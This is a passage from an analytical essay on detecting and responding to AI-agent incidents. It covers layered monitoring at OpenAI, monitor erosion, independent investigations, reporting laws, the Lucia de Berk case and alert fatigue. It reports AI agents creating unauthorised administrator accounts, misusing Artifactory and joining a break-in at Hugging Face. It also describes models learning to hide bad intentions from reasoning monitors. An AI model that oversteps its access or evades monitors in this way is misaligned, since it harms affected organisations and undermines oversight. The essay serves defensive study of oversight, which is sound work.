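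The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. The models were good at following up alerts but weak at looking for intrusions that had triggered no alert. On average they detected 75.4% of "intrusion entities" but only 58.8% of the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access. The administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in June were one such mechanism, and no alert had pointed to them.

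Every model was worse at planning than at detection. Wang and colleagues found that the models tended to apply the obvious first fix and rarely completed the rest. People did the same in several of the cases here, so an AI assistant trained on human practice may repeat the error faster. The benchmark gives models only machines that have already been attacked, so it cannot measure how often they would raise false alarms about healthy ones.

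OpenAI uses models for triage in several layers. Cheap classifiers screen activity first, a model reviews what they flag, and investigating agents examine the remaining cases before a person is paged. The first layer produces extra false alarms so that it misses less, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Activity from frontier training runs goes straight to the reviewing model.

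Screening layers spare staff most false alarms, but each layer can also miss a real incident. If four layers each passed on 90% of real incidents, independently of one another, only 66% would reach a person (0.9⁴). OpenAI partly guards against this by sending a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. The sample is unlikely to catch any particular missed incident, but it helps estimate how many there are. If the classifiers had missed ten separate incidents, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one appearing in the sample. At Hugging Face, AI-assisted triage connected the signals correctly but failed to call anyone, so triage systems also need a dependable way to reach a person.

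Monitoring may also gradually stop working. If developers penalise a model in training for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, it may learn to stop stating them without changing its behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore recommend that developers not use monitors' outputs to calculate reward.

### Independent investigations and reporting duties

METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that such investigations could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish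 the basic facts.

The later METR and Redwood study of the July attack fell well short of this because the researchers could not run the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI's own response was outside their scope. Even a full investigation would come too late to shorten the delay it examined, but it could help in the next case and catch explanations that suit the company. Anthropic took 41 days to replace its claim that its incidents were mainly an operational failure, and outsiders with access to the model could have run the same experiments. At GM, an engineer working for a plaintiff found the altered switch that the company's own investigators had missed. These examples make it plausible that independent investigators would help, but no one has yet compared AI incidents with and without them.

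Governments have added reporting deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident under the act involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and it is debatable whether it would qualify.

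The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

Both deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit recognition delay. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after making the connection, well within both deadlines, although its agents had been misusing Artifactory for three months. Such a deadline can even slightly reward a company for not looking. The European duty to keep track of incidents will counter this only if regulators check how thoroughly companies search.

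GM's five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect did not start while the company classed the ignition switch as a convenience problem, and staff kept the defect from the regulator even after recognising it in 2012. It is too early to know whether the newer AI rules will work better, but a reporting deadline alone seems unlikely to make anyone see a pattern sooner.

### Lucia de Berk

Linking scattered events too readily can also do great harm. In September 2001 a baby died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, and colleagues thought one nurse, Lucia de Berk, had been present at too many deaths and resuscitations. Investigators searched the records there and at another hospital where she had worked. A court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders.

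Henk Elffers, a statistician advising the court, calculated a probability of 1 in 342 million that a nurse would be on duty at so many incidents by chance. At the children's hospital, de Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all eight incidents happened during those shifts. If incidents fall on shifts at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 9 million. Elffers multiplied that by 27 because the same thing could have happened to any of the ward's 27 nurses. He then multiplied the result by the probabilities he had calculated for two wards at the other hospital.

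That last step was wrong, because multiplying such probabilities makes anyone who has worked in many places look guilty. If a nurse with an ordinary record had a probability of one half on each ward, the product after 20 wards would be less than one in a million.

The data had worse problems. Investigators used the incidents that first raised the suspicion as evidence to confirm it. People who already knew that de Berk was a suspect decided which events counted as suspicious, and they had more reason to look closely at her shifts than at anyone else's. Critics of the conviction also pointed out that the children's ward had recorded more deaths in the three years before she started than in the three years she worked there, so there may have been no cluster to explain.

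The calculation also treated all nurses as interchangeable, but they work different shift patterns, and some will see more emergencies for innocent reasons. The statisticians Richard Gill and Piet Groeneboom allowed for such differences, used corrected data and arrived at a probability of about 1 in 25. Other assumptions give other figures, but at 1 in 25, we would expect about ten nurses in a hospital of 250 to have a record like hers. To estimate the probability that she was innocent, which the original number did not measure, the court would also have had to consider how rare it is for a nurse to murder patients.

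The appeal court said it did not rely on the statistics. It relied heavily on medical evidence that de Berk had poisoned a baby with digoxin, a heart drug, and once it accepted that evidence, it required less proof for the other deaths. Later experts concluded that the baby had probably died naturally. The other cases then lost much of their support because they had depended on the poisoning finding. A Dutch court acquitted her in April 2010.

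The threshold formula does not justify such a conviction. Wrongly imprisoning someone for life does far more harm than needlessly pausing a computer test. If F is 99 times M, the required probability is 99%. The hospital could have justified a quiet, careful review of the deaths at a far lower probability, preferably by doctors who did not know which nurse had been on duty. The same precaution would help a security team. If someone suspects that several alerts belong together, they can first ask a colleague who hasn't heard the theory to classify them.

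### Alert fatigue

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and people who receive many false alarms start to ignore them. Most of the good evidence comes from medicine. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in a single month. They checked almost 13,000 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged about 89% of them false.

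A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert and prescribe the drug anyway, so an override doesn't prove fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring fatigue. They found that with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, doctors became about 30% less likely to accept one. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders tend to have complicated illnesses, which could explain part of the drop.

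Fatigue can make a low threshold for pausing harmful overall. Suppose that a team pauses at every alert with a 0.5% chance of being real and, after dozens of needless pauses, starts ignoring half of the real ones. It still pauses for nearly all the false alarms but now prevents only half the harm. Over 200 alerts, it loses up to 199 units to false alarms and saves an expected 150, so a policy that was worthwhile on paper does more harm than good. A company therefore needs to know how many pages its staff receive and how many are false, as well as how quickly the software sends them. OpenAI's rule is more likely to last if it applies to a few severe alerts a month than to several a night.

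In *99% False Positives*, a survey and interview study by Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues (2022), security analysts described many of their alarms as correct detections of behaviour that had a legitimate explanation. The researchers call these benign triggers. For example, an administrator running an approved scan sets off the same alarm as an intruder. The usual remedy is to tell the software to ignore scans from that source.

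Hacking evaluations set off many false alarms. The software could reduce these by ignoring attacks on the machines that a test has assigned as targets, while still alerting staff when an agent scans anything else. This would be safer than silencing every alert from the evaluation, which would have spared OpenAI's on-call staff some work in June 2026 but would also have suppressed the June 27 port-sweep alert that led them to the message board.
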